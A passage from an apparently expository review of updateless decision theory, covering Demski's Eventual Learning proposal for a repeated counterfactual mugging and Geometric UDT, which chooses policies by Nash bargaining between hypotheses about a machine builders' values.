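Macé and colleagues don't specify how to choose the revised prior. One popular suggestion is to preserve the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses when adding a new one. Critics reply that thinking of a new possibility can be a reason to favour one old hypothesis over another. Macé and colleagues also leave aside facts learned by calculation, and they haven't settled when an open-minded agent would want to make herself closed-minded. She might if other people found a closed mind easier to predict, since her commitments would then influence them more.

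Demski defends open-mindedness with a case in which the agent has thought of everything relevant. Omega tosses one fair coin. If the agent is unlucky, Omega asks her for $100 every week for ever. If she is lucky, she gets $10,000 every week for which Omega predicts that she would have paid. By her prior, paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 each week, so under UDT she never stops. After a hundred unlucky weeks, she has spent $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that did not happen. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once will feel foolish by then, and may feel even more foolish if Omega uses the same digit of pi every week instead of a coin.

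He considers a requirement called Eventual Learning, under which the agent may use old beliefs, but the date of the beliefs she uses must keep moving forward without limit. Suppose that in week t she uses her beliefs from week t/2. If she learns the result of a toss in week 10, she keeps paying through week 19, because she is still using beliefs from before the news, and stops in week 20. She would still pay in week 20 if Omega tossed a new coin, because in week 10 she didn't know how it would land. She would also eventually stop obeying the lizards.

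But this rule is unstable, as EDT is, because before the toss she would rather commit herself to keep paying after week 20. Demski has an imaginary critic raise this objection, and replies that it assumes she should trust her prior. An agent can expect her later beliefs to be better than her present ones without knowing what they will be, just as she can trust a better-informed friend. Similarly, if we wanted a machine to be updateless with our own prior, and had narrowed that prior down to two candidates, we would want the machine to find out which was right and use it, rather than act forever on a mixture of the two. He thinks the same applies to us, since we are also still working out which prior to endorse.

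This is a good reason not to freeze a prior too early, but it doesn't determine which discoveries should change the prior. Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. He leaves open whether ordinary UDT can satisfy it with some prior that is broad enough to learn from.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* turns some of these ideas into a formula. Suppose people build a machine that will fill the universe with either rainbows or puppies. They don't know which they value and consider the two equally likely, but the machine will find out within seconds of starting. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and a universe of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

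The best policy depends on whether these values concern only the world that turns out to be real. In a variant that Demski calls "nosy neighbors", people who value puppies care just as much about puppies in the world where they would have valued rainbows, and vice versa.

| Policy | Values concern one world | Values concern both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
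| Make whichever the builders value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, a machine that follows UDT does what its builders value. In the second, it makes rainbows even after learning that its builders value puppies.

*Geometric UDT* has the hypotheses bargain instead. If they can't agree, the machine does what an updateful agent would do. It chooses the policy π that maximizes

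(value of π under H₁ − fallback value under H₁) × (value of π under H₂ − fallback value under H₂) × …,

with one factor for each hypothesis, considering only policies that leave no hypothesis worse off. This is the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed. In the nosy case, the fallback gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Always making rainbows would give them 200 and 0, so the puppy hypothesis blocks it. No other policy is better for one hypothesis without being worse for the other, and the machine makes what its builders value.

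If each product were twice as easy to make in the other hypothesis's world, a trade would benefit both hypotheses. Making puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world would give them 180 and 200.

The chosen policy is also best under some fixed prior, so the machine still counts as following UDT. But this "fair" prior may differ from the "honest" prior that expresses the machine's uncertainty. In the nosy example, a fair prior assigns a probability of 9/19 to rainbows and 10/19 to puppies. Under that prior, always making rainbows scores no better than making what the builders value.

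A commenter objects that if the builders' values extend equally to both worlds, the machine should just make rainbows, because they take fewer resources. The reply is that this would be right if the even odds described what the builders want. But if the builders have definite values and the odds only express their ignorance of what those values are, always making rainbows risks an avoidable disaster.

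The method may advise refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying costs the agent $10 under heads and gains her nothing there, so the method rules it out. Suppose a second predictor offers the mirror image of the deal on the same coin, asking for $10 after tails and giving $100 after heads. Accepting both deals leaves the agent $90 better off under each hypothesis, so she pays whichever way the coin lands. But if "the coin is fair" counts as a single hypothesis, she pays Omega even without the second deal, as she would under ordinary UDT. Her decision therefore depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. Demski suggests raising each factor to the power of its hypothesis's probability, which makes the result less sensitive to the division.

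The method also fails when hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose the machine gives some probability to puppies being good and some to their being equally bad. Whatever helps one of these hypotheses harms the other, so neither can gain. The product is then always zero, and the formula can't distinguish the fallback from a policy that would benefit every other hypothesis. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can improve on the fallback without harming some hypothesis. Demski suggests that it might be enough to satisfy a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the true one, but he doesn't say how to choose the coalition, and he hasn't proved that an agent who followed Geometric UDT would keep it.
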